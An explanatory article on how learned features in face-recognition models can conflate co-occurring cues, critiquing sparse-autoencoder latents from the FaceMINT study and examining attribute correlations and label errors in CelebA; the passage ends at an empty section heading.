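# Confounded concepts in learned image features

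## What is a learned image feature, and when is it a single concept?

A learned image feature is a pattern inside an image model that responds to something visible in pictures, such as a beard, a hat or glasses. The model learns these features during training, without a programmer specifying them. Researchers find them afterwards by searching the model's internal numbers and looking at the images that produce a strong response. They then give each feature a short name, which is a guess about what it responds to.

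A guess about what a feature represents can be wrong because visible properties of images, or cues, often occur together. Beards, grey hair and wrinkles often appear on the same faces, so a feature named "beard" may respond partly to age. A feature is confounded when it is named after one cue but its activation also depends on other cues that accompany that one in the data.

### From an image to an embedding

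A face-recognition system starts from a photograph that software has aligned, scaled and cropped around the face. A neural network turns the pixels into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding or, in biometrics, a template. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) examined two such networks, FaceNet, which produces 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace, which produces 512. The system judges whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

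Training uses only identity labels, pulling embeddings of the same person together and pushing embeddings of different people apart. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting distances between embeddings on a public set of face photographs. In one ArcFace model, the average distance was 0.290 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people.

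Such an embedding keeps a good deal more than identity, although in principle it could discard everything else. Terhörst and colleagues trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from templates alone. The classifier exceeded 90% balanced accuracy (accuracy that gives equal weight to faces with and without the attribute) for 39 of them, and for another 35 it did so on the half of the faces where it was most confident. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, it separated bearded from beardless faces with a balanced accuracy of 92.1% on FaceNet templates and 90.8% on ArcFace ones.

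These traits also affect where faces lie in the space. Leroy and colleagues found that male and female faces occupy visibly separate regions, although the training objective does not require this. Across five models, the distances between faces depended most on the attributes that vary least between photographs of the same person.

A classifier can score well on beards by detecting anything that usually occurs with them, so none of this shows that the embedding represents "beard" separately. For example, Terhörst and colleagues attributed the high predictability of the label "attractive woman" to its strong correlation with accessories.

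### Directions and activations

An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 axes. A direction is a line in that space, and researchers write it as another list of 512 numbers, usually scaled to length 1. They measure how strongly an image activates a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With three numbers instead of 512, the embedding (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) and the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) give 0.40 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.46. Moving the embedding half a unit along the direction raises this value by 0.5, wherever the embedding started.

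The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a direction in a model's internal state should correspond to anything visible. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in detail. Under this hypothesis, if an input contains several features, each with some strength, the internal state is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. The strengths can depend on the pixels in any way, however complicated, and only the last step, from strengths to internal state, has to be linear. Many features also apply a rule to the value along their direction, such as setting everything below a threshold to zero. A feature in the full sense is the direction together with that rule.

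The most obvious directions to inspect are the embedding's axes, which are its single units, but these are hard to interpret. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) analysed the 512 top-layer units of a face-recognition network on 22,357 images of 3,531 people. Every unit helped to tell people apart. About 72% of the units also differed between male and female faces and about 55% varied with the angle of the head, though each of these factors explained less than half a percent of a typical unit's variance. When the researchers looked at combinations of units, identity, gender and viewpoint fell largely into different sets of directions. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) had reported units that particular people strongly excite or inhibit. The two findings are compatible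 because a unit can help to distinguish many people without representing any one of them.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also activates each neighbour's direction at strength 0.31. The network either filters out this interference or works despite it.

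The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can use them to represent many more features than it has neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, describes such a network as a compressed version of a hypothetical larger network in which each neuron represents a single concept.

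Superposition causes little interference only when the features that share space seldom appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that rare features are the natural candidates because most potential collisions between them never happen. This helps distinguish polysemanticity from confounding. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses "polysemantic" only for neurons that respond to unrelated features, and treats superposition as one possible cause. A viewer who looks through enough images for such a neuron will notice that they don't belong together. The cues in a confounded feature do occur together in photographs, so its images can look like a single category.

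### Two ways of finding directions

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that points from a model's embeddings of images without a concept towards its embeddings of images with it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to fit a CAV in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. The common method trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings and uses its weights as the direction. A variant, the Pattern-CAV, predicts the embeddings from the labels instead. With yes-or-no labels, this is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the average embedding of images without the concept from the average of those with it. In both methods, the researcher chooses the concept before finding the direction, and the activation is a graded value with no threshold. The labels record only whether each image contains the chosen concept, not what else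 is in the image. In CelebA, Erogullari and colleagues obtained similar directions for "beard" and "necktie", which often appear together in pictures of men.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them; its training balances accurate reconstruction against the amount of activation. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one with 24,576 units, or latents, on the image model CLIP. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, in *FaceMINT*, a study of two face-recognition models, used 65,536 latents for templates of 512 numbers. The standard rule for a latent, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write it, is

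activation = ReLU(w · x + b),

where x is the embedding, w the latent's reading direction, b a learned constant and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If b is negative it acts as a threshold, and the latent stays at zero until w · x exceeds the size of b. To rebuild the embedding, the SAE multiplies each activation by a separate output direction and adds up the results.

Researchers name a latent after the SAE has learned it. They collect its top-activating images, the ones on which it is strongest, and describe what those images have in common. Stevens and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an SAE can find features that nobody thought to label. However, the name depends on what viewers happen to notice in a particular set of images.

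### Four response patterns

Suppose a researcher sorts face images into a two-by-two table by age (younger or older) and beard (absent or present). A feature labeled "beard" could respond to the four cells in several ways. The values below are invented for illustration, and 1 means full activation.

| Response pattern | Younger, no beard | Younger, beard | Older, no beard | Older, beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
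| Pure beard feature | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either-or feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, threshold 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The name "beard" is accurate only for the pure beard feature. The weighted sum adds 0.6 for a beard and 0.4 for age, so an older face without a beard still produces a moderate response. A conjunction is active only when both cues are present, and an either-or feature is fully active when at least one is. If named "beard", all three are confounded, but they need different corrections. The conjunction needs a longer name, while the weighted sum might be separable into two directions.

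The last row is harder to interpret. If we apply the rule of an SAE latent with b = −0.6 to the weighted sum, the four values are −0.6, 0, −0.2 and 0.4 before the ReLU, and 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 after it. The feature fires only for older bearded faces, as a conjunction would, although its direction just adds the two cues. Some SAEs instead use a JumpReLU, which zeroes values below a threshold and leaves the others unchanged. Applied to the original weighted sum with a threshold slightly above 0.6, it outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, so we can't distinguish the feature from the conjunction in the table by its final activations in these four cells.

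With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary ReLU gives 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, which resembles a beard feature that is stronger on older faces. So the same direction can look like a mixture, a conjunction or a slightly uneven beard feature, depending on the threshold.

It follows that a latent's silence on younger bearded men is weak evidence that the model has combined age and beard into one category. The values before the threshold are more informative. In the weighted sum, a beard adds 0.6 to a younger face and 0.6 to an older one. If earlier layers of the network had already computed the combination, and the latent simply read it off, a beard would add nothing to a younger face and a full unit to an older one. (Real embeddings need not add cues this neatly, and noise blurs the cells, but the contrast still tells a researcher what to look for.)

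Top-activating images do not distinguish the cases. The weighted sum and the conjunction, with or without the threshold, respond most strongly to images from the last cell, so a viewer sees older bearded men. The top images for a pure beard feature can also show mostly older bearded men, because the feature responds equally to both bearded cells and its top images reflect the proportions in the dataset. If 90% of the bearded faces in a dataset belong to older men, about 230 of the top 256 images will show older men, and a careful viewer may well include age in the feature's name.

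### Single in which vocabulary?

The discussion so far assumes that "older" and "beard" are the right units for counting concepts, a choice that the theory does not settle. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed to none. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. Every direction would then be a single feature, and it would be pointless to ask whether one mixes several concepts. They objected that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat + car" looks like a mixture of two. A narrower definition admits only properties that humans understand, but a model may rely on structure that nobody has a word for. The definition they leaned towards counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, which they conceded is slightly circular.

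By that last standard, "older bearded man" might be one feature, though a human labeller would count "older", "bearded" and "man" as three. Separating them has no obvious benefit for a recognition network, since a person's sex changes little between photographs, and a combination of fairly stable traits can help distinguish people as well as any single trait can. The labeller's concepts can be divided further too. CelebA has separate labels for goatees, moustaches, sideburns and five o'clock shadow, so a "pure" beard feature would be a mixture under those labels.

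The arithmetic also depends on which concepts are used as units. If the units are "older" and "beard", no weighted sum produces the conjunction's 0, 0, 0, 1, because the zeros for images with only one attribute require both weights to be zero, which makes the response to images with both attributes zero as well. If the unit is "older bearded man", the same responses are a linear feature with weight 1. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

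We therefore can't say whether a feature is a single concept until someone chooses a list of cues. Then experiments can test whether the feature's response changes with more than one cue on the list. In interpretability work, the list usually comes from the feature's name. Rot and colleagues, for example, label one latent "Older men, beards". This name describes the latent in human terms, so a test of the label has to vary age, sex and beard separately, even if the network never separates them.

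## What have researchers found inside face-recognition models?

The label "Older men, beards" comes from a search without a preset list of attributes. Terhörst and colleagues had tested face templates for traits they chose beforehand. Rot and Grm (2024), in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, instead decomposed the templates with an SAE and named the parts afterwards. Rot and colleagues extended this approach in FaceMINT and released a software library of the same name. They applied four types of SAE to two recognition networks, asked 89 people to describe the top-activating images, and edited photographs to see whether the latents responded.

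### How the FaceMINT study searched for features

The two networks are AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer that also estimates age, expression and other facial attributes. The photographs came from Glint360K, a public dataset that combines several large face collections. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, puts the dataset's size at about 17 million templates. The FaceMINT researchers aligned each face, reduced it to 112 by 112 pixels and stored its template. They trained the SAEs on these templates, not on the photographs.

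All the SAEs rebuilt the templates almost exactly. One was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. For its AdaFace version, Todorov and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between original and rebuilt templates, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The number of latents active on an average face ranged from 200 to 941. The JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace, which the beard and bindi latents come from, used the most. A template has only 512 numbers, and 512 suitable directions are enough to rebuild any template perfectly, so good reconstruction is no evidence that the 941 latents correspond to meaningful parts of a face.

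Each SAE had 65,536 latents, too many to inspect, so the researchers sampled 200 from each. They considered only latents that fire on between one image in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Rarer latents had too few images to interpret, except where they responded to a single person. The vast majority of the latents they looked at that fired on more than a tenth of the dataset had no discernible pattern. They also rejected latents whose activating images all showed one person. Two examiners then independently looked at up to 256 of the images that activated each remaining latent most strongly, and counted the latent as interpretable if they agreed on what the images had in common.

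The latents in this sample are easier to name than most, and they make up a small share of those active on an average face. The sample includes only latents that fire on at most one image in 1,000. Even if all 65,536 latents were that rare, an average face would activate no more than 66. An average face activates 941 latents in the AdaFace JumpReLU SAE, so at least 875 of them fire too often to qualify. Rot and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few latents have an apparent interpretation, but they give no overall rate.

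The researchers also tried to generate an image that would activate each latent as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from noise and adjusts the image step by step, using an untrained network to keep it similar to a natural picture (a method called Deep Image Prior). If the resulting image shows the same thing as the top photographs, it supports the label. The procedure did not produce a coherent picture for about 20% of the sampled AdaFace latents and 75% of the SwinFace ones.

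### What viewers saw in the images

The study presents sixteen labelled latents, eight from each network. In the table below, "agreed" is the share of survey respondents whose own description resembled the researchers' label, and "accepted" is the share of those respondents who thought the generated image showed the same concept. The last two columns give the number of different people in the 256 top-activating images and the number of those images that show the person who appears most often. A dash means the researchers report no figure.

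| Label | Network | Agreed | Accepted | People | Most images of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | AdaFace | 97.7% | 100% | 122 | 8 |
| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace | 98.9% | 100% | 132 | 16 |
| Overweight | AdaFace | 59.6% | – | 87 | 31 |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace | 97.7% | 86.5% | 65 | 77 |
| Baseball caps | AdaFace | – | – | 108 | 61 |
| Young male Asians | AdaFace | 95.5% | 88.2% | 50 | 47 |
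| Bindi | AdaFace | 88.8% | 46.8% | 41 | 92 |
| Bald white men | AdaFace | 97.7% | 70.1% | 246 | 3 |
| Squinting | SwinFace | 24.7% | 57.1% | 170 | 8 |
| Eyeglasses | SwinFace | – | – | 128 | 26 |
| Dark hair, background | SwinFace | – | – | 71 | 106 |
| Arab headdress | SwinFace | – | – | 165 | 15 |
| Nasolabial folds | SwinFace | – | – | 225 | 7 |
| Large forehead | SwinFace | 16.9% | – | 233 | 5 |
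| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace | 95.5% | – | 234 | 4 |
| Red cheeks | SwinFace | 19.1% | 66.6% | 230 | 6 |

The respondents came from the researchers' own research groups and social media circles, and nine of them were experts in biometrics. Most respondents gave a matching description for eight of the eleven surveyed labels. Both examiners had agreed on the other three, "Squinting", "Red cheeks" and "Large forehead", but at most a quarter of respondents gave a matching description for each, so agreement between two examiners is evidently weak support for a label.

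High agreement also has limits as evidence, because the researchers accepted any description that mentioned a similar concept. They counted "Indian women" as agreeing with "Bindi", "white beards" with "Older men, beards" and "bald" with "Bald white men". The survey shows that viewers recognised a common theme in the images, but not which of the visible cues activates the latent. Respondents looking at the same photographs can't tell that any better than the examiners can.

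The researchers ran a race classifier on the top 256 images for the latent labelled "Bald white men", and it classified 172 of the faces as "White". Some of the other 84 may be classifier errors, but the latent clearly depends more on baldness than on whatever the classifier recognises as white.

Rot and colleagues also report that the two networks share many concepts, which they take as a sign that different networks learn similar features. But none of the sixteen published labels appears for both networks. The SAEs for the two networks were trained on the same photographs, so any shared concepts could come from the dataset.

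### "Older men, beards"

To test some of the labels, the researchers edited photographs to remove the named attribute and ran the edited versions through the same network and SAE. They removed beards, caps, glasses and bindis, and added hair to bald heads. The table gives average values before and after each edit. Template similarity is the cosine similarity between the templates of the original and edited photographs.

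| Edit | Images | Activation | Active latents | Template similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard removed | 16 | 1.67 → 0.00 | 942 → 940 | 0.73 |
| Hair added | 16 | 0.47 → 0.02 | 199 → 199 | 0.75 |
| Baseball cap removed | 16 | 1.52 → 0.00 | 942 → 941 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses removed | 16 | 0.17 → 0.002 | 302 → 300 | 0.88 |
| Bindi removed | 62 | 1.73 → 0.39 | 942 → 941 | 0.58 |

The beard latent's average activation fell from 1.67 to zero when the beards were edited out of 16 faces, with no measurable variation among the edited faces. An older man's face did not activate the latent at all without the beard.

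Unedited photographs support the same conclusion. The researchers compared the 256 images on which the latent was most active with 256 on which it was least active. An age classifier estimated that every face in the first set was over 60. The second set included older men without beards and bearded men who weren't old, but no older men with beards. It offered few beardless older faces for comparison, since the classifier placed only ten of its 256 people at 60 or above. A latent that is active on at most one image in 1,000 has zero activation on all the rest, so the images on which it is "least active" are close to a random sample of the dataset.

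Beards and men over 60 each appear in far more than one in 1,000 photographs, so a latent that responded to every beard, or to every older man, would fire too often to enter the sample.

These results fit either a conjunction of age and beard or a weighted sum of the two with a high threshold. The latent does have a threshold because it comes from a JumpReLU SAE, and the researchers published only its final activations.

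A third possibility is that the latent responds to white or grey beards. It would then not activate for clean-shaven older men or younger men with dark beards, its top images would show men over 60, and removing the beard would stop it from activating. Several respondents described the images as "white beards" or "older men with white beards". The age classifier can't settle this, because it is applied to the same photographs and may itself use a white beard as a sign of age.

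A complete test would require editing age and beard colour, but the researchers edited neither. Removing a white beard may also make a man look younger, and the study gives no age estimates for the edited photographs. The beard edits therefore show that activating the latent requires a beard, or something that disappears with it. The evidence that it also requires age comes entirely from unedited photographs, in which age, hair colour and skin texture change together.

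### "Bindi"

A bindi is a coloured mark worn on the forehead, mainly by South Asian women. Edits to remove it lowered the latent's average activation from 1.73 to 0.39, a little under a quarter of the original. Some activation remained even though a bindi is small and separate from the rest of the face, which should make it easier to remove cleanly than a beard. The edited values had a standard deviation of 0.41. Since activations can't be negative, a standard deviation this close to the average suggests that the latent fell to zero or nearly zero on some faces and stayed well above 0.39 on others.

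Imperfect editing could explain the remaining activation of 0.39. If an edit left a trace of the bindi, or a patch of skin that the network still detects as one, a latent that responds only to bindis would still fire. But the template similarity of 0.58 is the lowest of the five edits, so on average, removing a bindi changed the template more than removing a beard or a baseball cap. Either AdaFace is unusually sensitive to bindis or the edits altered more than the bindi. If the edits altered more, part of the fall from 1.73 to 0.39 comes from those other changes, and the bindi accounts for less of the activation than the table suggests.

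The latent may also respond to cues that accompany bindis in photographs. Respondents mentioned "Indian women" and "Indian older women", and these cues would still contribute to a weighted sum after the bindi was gone. Responses to the generated image give this reading some support. Of the 79 respondents who had agreed with the label, only 37 thought the image showed the same concept, the lowest rate for any latent in the survey. For "Infants" and "Caricatures, comics", everyone who agreed with the label also accepted the image. However, the low rate is at most weak evidence, because the method may be poor at drawing small marks.

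Identity may also explain part of the activation. The top 256 images show only 41 people, one of whom appears 92 times. Photographs of the same person have similar embeddings, so a latent that fires strongly on one photograph of a woman will tend to fire on many others of her. If the latent responds partly to the faces of a few women who often wear a bindi, removing the bindi would leave some activation. Identity can't be the whole explanation if the edits changed little besides the bindi, because the activation fell by more than three quarters while the people stayed the same.

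The average can't distinguish between these explanations, but the 62 individual results might. If the leftover activation was concentrated in a few women, that would suggest identity was the cause. If it was highest where the forehead still looked marked, the cause would be the edits.

### Identity and pose in the top images

Rot and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by counting the different people in the top images for all sixteen latents. They found 144 on average, compared with 196 in the least active images, which is close to the number in a random sample of 256 images. They concluded that the latents are only marginally more focused on identity than random images are.

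That is fair on average, but the latents vary widely. The top images for "Bald white men" show 246 people, more than a random sample would, while those for "Bindi" show 41 and those for "Young male Asians" show 50. One person appears in 30% of the images for "Older men, beards" and 41% of those for "Dark hair, background". The researchers excluded only latents that fire on just one person, so latents like these remained.

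When one person appears repeatedly in a latent's top images, it is harder to tell what the latent detects. For example, 77 photographs of one man share his bone structure, his skin and often his clothes, and the latent could be responding to any of these. The repetition doesn't prove that the latent responds to identity, because someone with a long white beard in every photograph would also dominate the top images of a latent that detects white beards. In the follow-up, Todorov and colleagues removed repeated identities from the top images before checking whether the remaining images matched a label.

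The results on pose are more reassuring. The researchers estimated how far each head was turned to the left or right and found no statistically significant difference between the most and least active images for any latent. The average angle was within five degrees of straight ahead in every set. The spread differed for some latents. For "Older men, beards", the standard deviation was 13 degrees in the most active images and 20 in the least active ones. Still, nothing suggests that any of the sixteen labeled latents actually tracks head pose. The researchers also found no patterns in lighting or background, although they had included "background" in the label of one SwinFace latent.

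### "Mouth obstructed"

The SwinFace latent "Mouth obstructed" is nearly the reverse of "Bindi". Its top images show 234 people, none more than four times, so identity is unlikely to explain its activations. In the survey, 95.5% of respondents gave a matching description. However, the researchers report no edits for this latent and could not generate a coherent image for it.

The label therefore depends on what people saw in the photographs, and even the descriptions that matched it differ. Some respondents wrote that there was something in the mouth, others that an object was in front of it or near it. An object can be in or near the mouth without hiding much of it, as with a cigarette or a hand resting on the chin. The latent could respond to the loss of visible detail around the lips, to the presence of an object, or to the way people hold their faces when they eat, smoke or play an instrument.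 One respondent wrote "Same expression", which the researchers counted as disagreeing with the label.

The study doesn't support calling this latent a microphone detector, even though photographs of singers and speakers often show a microphone in front of the mouth. Microphones come up only in the survey, where one respondent wrote "instrument/mic near face", and the researchers counted this as a match for "Mouth obstructed". Even if many of the top images contained microphones, the latent might respond in the same way to a cup or a hand.

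### Did the edits leave the other latents alone?

In most of the edits, the number of active latents fell by about one. Rot and colleagues infer that only the latent they had interpreted switched off, and on this basis they call the SAE representations "highly disentangled."

The count can't support that inference, because it doesn't record which latents are active. If an edit switched off 50 latents and switched on 49 others, the count would also fall by one. The SAE uses almost the same number of latents even for very different faces. The average was 942 for the unedited photographs of bearded men, of people in baseball caps and of women with bindis, with a standard deviation of one or less in each group. For "Bald white men" the count is even less useful, because that latent comes from a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents in advance.

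The template similarities show that much more changed. Before the edits, the bearded men's templates had an average length of 21.8. If the beard latent's output direction has length 1, as is common, switching the latent off would move the template by 1.67 units, and the similarity between the old and new templates would be at least 0.997. The measured similarity was 0.73, which for templates of this length corresponds to a movement of about 16 units, nearly ten times what the beard latent could account for. The SAE reconstructs templates almost perfectly, so the rest of the movement must appear in its other latents, as changes in their strength or in which ones are active.

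Some of this change is legitimate, because removing a beard exposes the chin and jaw, and a system with separate latents for those should register them. The edited faces also remained recognisable, since the average similarities were all well above the networks' thresholds for accepting two photographs as the same person (0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace). But a beard edit that moves the template this far has changed many things that the network encodes, so the change appears in more than the beard latent. Listing the active latents and their strengths before and after each edit would show how many others responded, and whether any of them also respond to beards.

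## Which visual cues occur together in image datasets, and why?

Age, grey hair and beards vary together in the FaceMINT photographs, so the photographs could not show whether the latent named "Older men, beards" depends on age. The strength of such correlations depends partly on people's bodies and habits, and partly on how the photographs were gathered and labelled.

### The datasets

Most published figures on facial attributes come from CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022, *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*). Its 40 labels include "male", "young", "gray hair" and "no beard". The researchers who released CelebA in 2015 said that a professional company had supplied the labels but did not explain how its staff decided them.

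Glint360K, the source of the FaceMINT photographs, covers about 360,000 people. It records who is in each photograph but has no attribute labels, so nobody can measure the correlation between age and beards directly from it. FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ), which researchers mainly use to train image generators, contains 70,000 high-resolution portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It isn't limited to celebrities, and it also has no attribute labels.

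In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on CelebA and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older set of about 13,200 photographs. They used these classifiers to label 3.3 million photographs of about 9,100 people for 47 attributes. They discarded low-confidence predictions, which left about a fifth of the labels undefined.

### A constructed example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 faces. Of the 200 with beards, 120 belong to older people. Of the 800 without beards, 160 belong to older people.

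| | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No beard | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The usual measure of how strongly two cues go together is the Pearson correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, and for yes-or-no cues it is 0 when one cue is equally common with and without the other. To compute it from the table, we multiply the two cells where the cues agree (both present or both absent), subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

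r = (120 × 640 − 80 × 160) / √(200 × 800 × 280 × 720) = 64,000 / 179,600 ≈ 0.36

Even with a correlation of only 0.36, 60% of the bearded faces are older, compared with 20% of the others. In 760 of the 1,000 faces, both cues are present or both are absent, so a feature for beards and a feature for age would respond in the same way. They would respond differently only to the remaining 240.

The smallest cell, younger bearded faces, has 80 images. If the dataset had 20 photographs per person, as CelebA does on average, those 80 images might show only four men. The cells also shrink quickly as cues are added. In a random CelebA sample that Wu and colleagues examined, about 7.5% of the faces had the label "eyeglasses". At that rate, only six of the 80 younger bearded faces would have glasses if glasses were unrelated to age and beards. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would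 add images to every cell but leave the correlation at 0.36.

### Correlations in CelebA

Erogullari and colleagues plotted the correlations between CelebA's labels and found two distinct blocks, one of attributes associated with men and one of attributes associated with women. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, a study of how to remove a concept from an embedding, list the strongest correlations for each label in CelebA's training images. They give sizes without signs, as in this selection:

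| Labels | Size of correlation |
|---|---|
| Heavy makeup, wearing lipstick | 0.82 |
| Male, wearing lipstick | 0.80 |
| Smiling, high cheekbones | 0.69 |
| Male, heavy makeup | 0.68 |
| Smiling, mouth slightly open | 0.53 |
| Male, no beard | 0.52 |
| Young, attractive | 0.42 |
| Young, gray hair | 0.35 |
| Male, wearing necktie | 0.30 |
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.21 |

The correlation between "young" and "gray hair" is about as strong as the one in the constructed example. Age and beards are less correlated in CelebA than in the example. "No beard" is not among the five labels most correlated with "young", and the fifth of those has a correlation of 0.32, so the correlation for "no beard" is no higher. By the same reasoning, the correlation between "young" and "eyeglasses" is at most 0.20.

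Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, found that baldness correlated positively with grey hair and eyeglasses, and negatively with youth. However, they compared directions they computed inside an image model, and the directions for two attributes can be more or less similar than the dataset's labels for those attributes.

*Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (Shen and Liu, 2016) reports a correlation of −0.5222 between the labels "male" and "no beard". This is close to the strongest correlation possible, given how often each label occurs. In Wu and colleagues' random sample, about 44% of the faces had the label "male" and about 16% lacked the label "no beard". Even if all the bearded faces were male, the correlation would be only −0.50, because most men in the sample have no beard. A moderate correlation can therefore occur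 even when one combination of labels, in this case bearded women, is missing from the data.

### Where the correlations come from

Shen and Liu attribute the link between "male" and "no beard" to biology, on the grounds that only men have beards. Biology also links grey hair to age, and it probably explains much of the correlation between smiling and an open mouth, because a broad smile parts the lips.

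Lipstick correlates with sex even more strongly than beards do, but the reason is custom. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2021) points out that hairstyle depends heavily on gender and ethnicity. Bindis are probably a stronger case. By custom, most people who wear them are South Asian women, so we can infer that photographs of bindis also tend to show dark hair and certain styles of jewellery and dress. Neither CelebA nor MAAD-Face labels bindis, so their data can't show how strong these links are.

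Other cues occur together because of the occasion being photographed. Public figures often appear in pictures while they are speaking or singing, which would put a microphone, an open mouth and a raised hand in the same image. This is also an inference, because CelebA has no label for microphones. Wu and colleagues do mention that an annotator can't judge the mouth when someone holds a microphone in front of their face. They marked 797 CelebA images, about four in 1,000, as not showing enough of the mouth to tell whether it was open, though they had not checked every image by hand. The FaceMINT latent "Mouth obstructed" fires on at most one image in 1,000, so if hidden mouths are as common in Glint360K as in CelebA, it doesn't fire on most of them.

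The way people assemble a dataset can also create correlations that have no basis in biology or custom. For example, ten women might supply all the bindi photographs in a dataset, 20 each, and three of them might wear the same kind of earrings in every picture. Those earrings would then appear in 30% of the bindi photographs, even if women who wear bindis are no more likely than others to own them. This is a realistic concern, since several FaceMINT latents have top images in which one person appears dozens of times.

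Repeated photographs add to the problem because each one puts the same combination of cues in the dataset again. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same photograph of a face, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. The pairs involve 3,094 people, about 30% of those in the dataset.

A face recognition network may also learn to rely on features that recur across a person's photographs. In a study of recognition biases, Terhörst and colleagues found that both FaceNet and ArcFace recognised people with beards more accurately than people without them. They suggest that many men keep a beard for years, so the same beard appears in a man's training and test photographs and the networks learn to identify him partly by it.

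Finally, annotators can create a correlation through their own judgements. The link between "young" and "attractive" in CelebA reflects whom the annotators found attractive. In LFW, most of the faces labelled "attractive man" are women's, according to the MAAD-Face paper by Terhörst and colleagues.

### How accurate the labels are

Wu and colleagues asked two people to label the same 1,000 CelebA images independently for all 40 attributes. The two agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. They disagreed on three images for "eyeglasses", all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed on 512 images for "high cheekbones", about as many as if both had labelled at random.

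The researchers then checked CelebA's own labels for the 12 consistent attributes, using a consensus between two annotators as the correct answer. The error rates were often very different for the two values of a label:

| Attribute | Errors where CelebA has "yes" | Errors where CelebA has "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
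| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |

Some of these errors may depend on how much of the photograph the annotator saw. Wu and colleagues judged cropped faces, and they suspect that the original annotators saw the full photographs, where a necktie is easier to see. They attribute the errors about beards to short facial hair, which one annotator may call a beard and another stubble.

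CelebA's "no beard" labels differ in only 119 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs, and Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on only 34 of 1,000 images. So the 39.2% probably arose because the two groups used different definitions, which each applied fairly consistently.

The choice of definition changes the correlation with sex. If we correct the random sample using these error rates, the share of bearded faces falls from about 16% to 11%. The strongest possible correlation between "male" and "no beard" then weakens from −0.50 to about −0.40, even though it is still only men who have beards. If the same errors applied to the constructed example, 39.2% of the 200 faces labeled as bearded would really be beardless. If those errors fell evenly across ages, only 49 of the 80 younger faces labeled as bearded would have a beard.

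Wu and colleagues' annotators could not agree at all on "high cheekbones", yet CelebA's own values for it differ in only 343 of the duplicate pairs, about 7%, so the original annotators must have used a fairly stable rule. Since the label has a correlation of 0.69 with "smiling", they may have been marking cheeks raised by a smile instead of the shape of the bone. If so, much of the correlation comes from how they interpreted the label.

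Random labeling errors tend to hide correlations between cues, but errors can create correlations when annotators use one cue to decide another. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) reports that CelebA's labels are inconsistent between photographs of the same person. In Terhörst and colleagues' MAAD-Face paper, three people checked 100 images per attribute and agreed with 85% of CelebA's labels, 72% of LFW's and 91% of MAAD-Face's. The researchers advise treating these figures as indicators because they reflect three people's opinions.

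### What happens with new images

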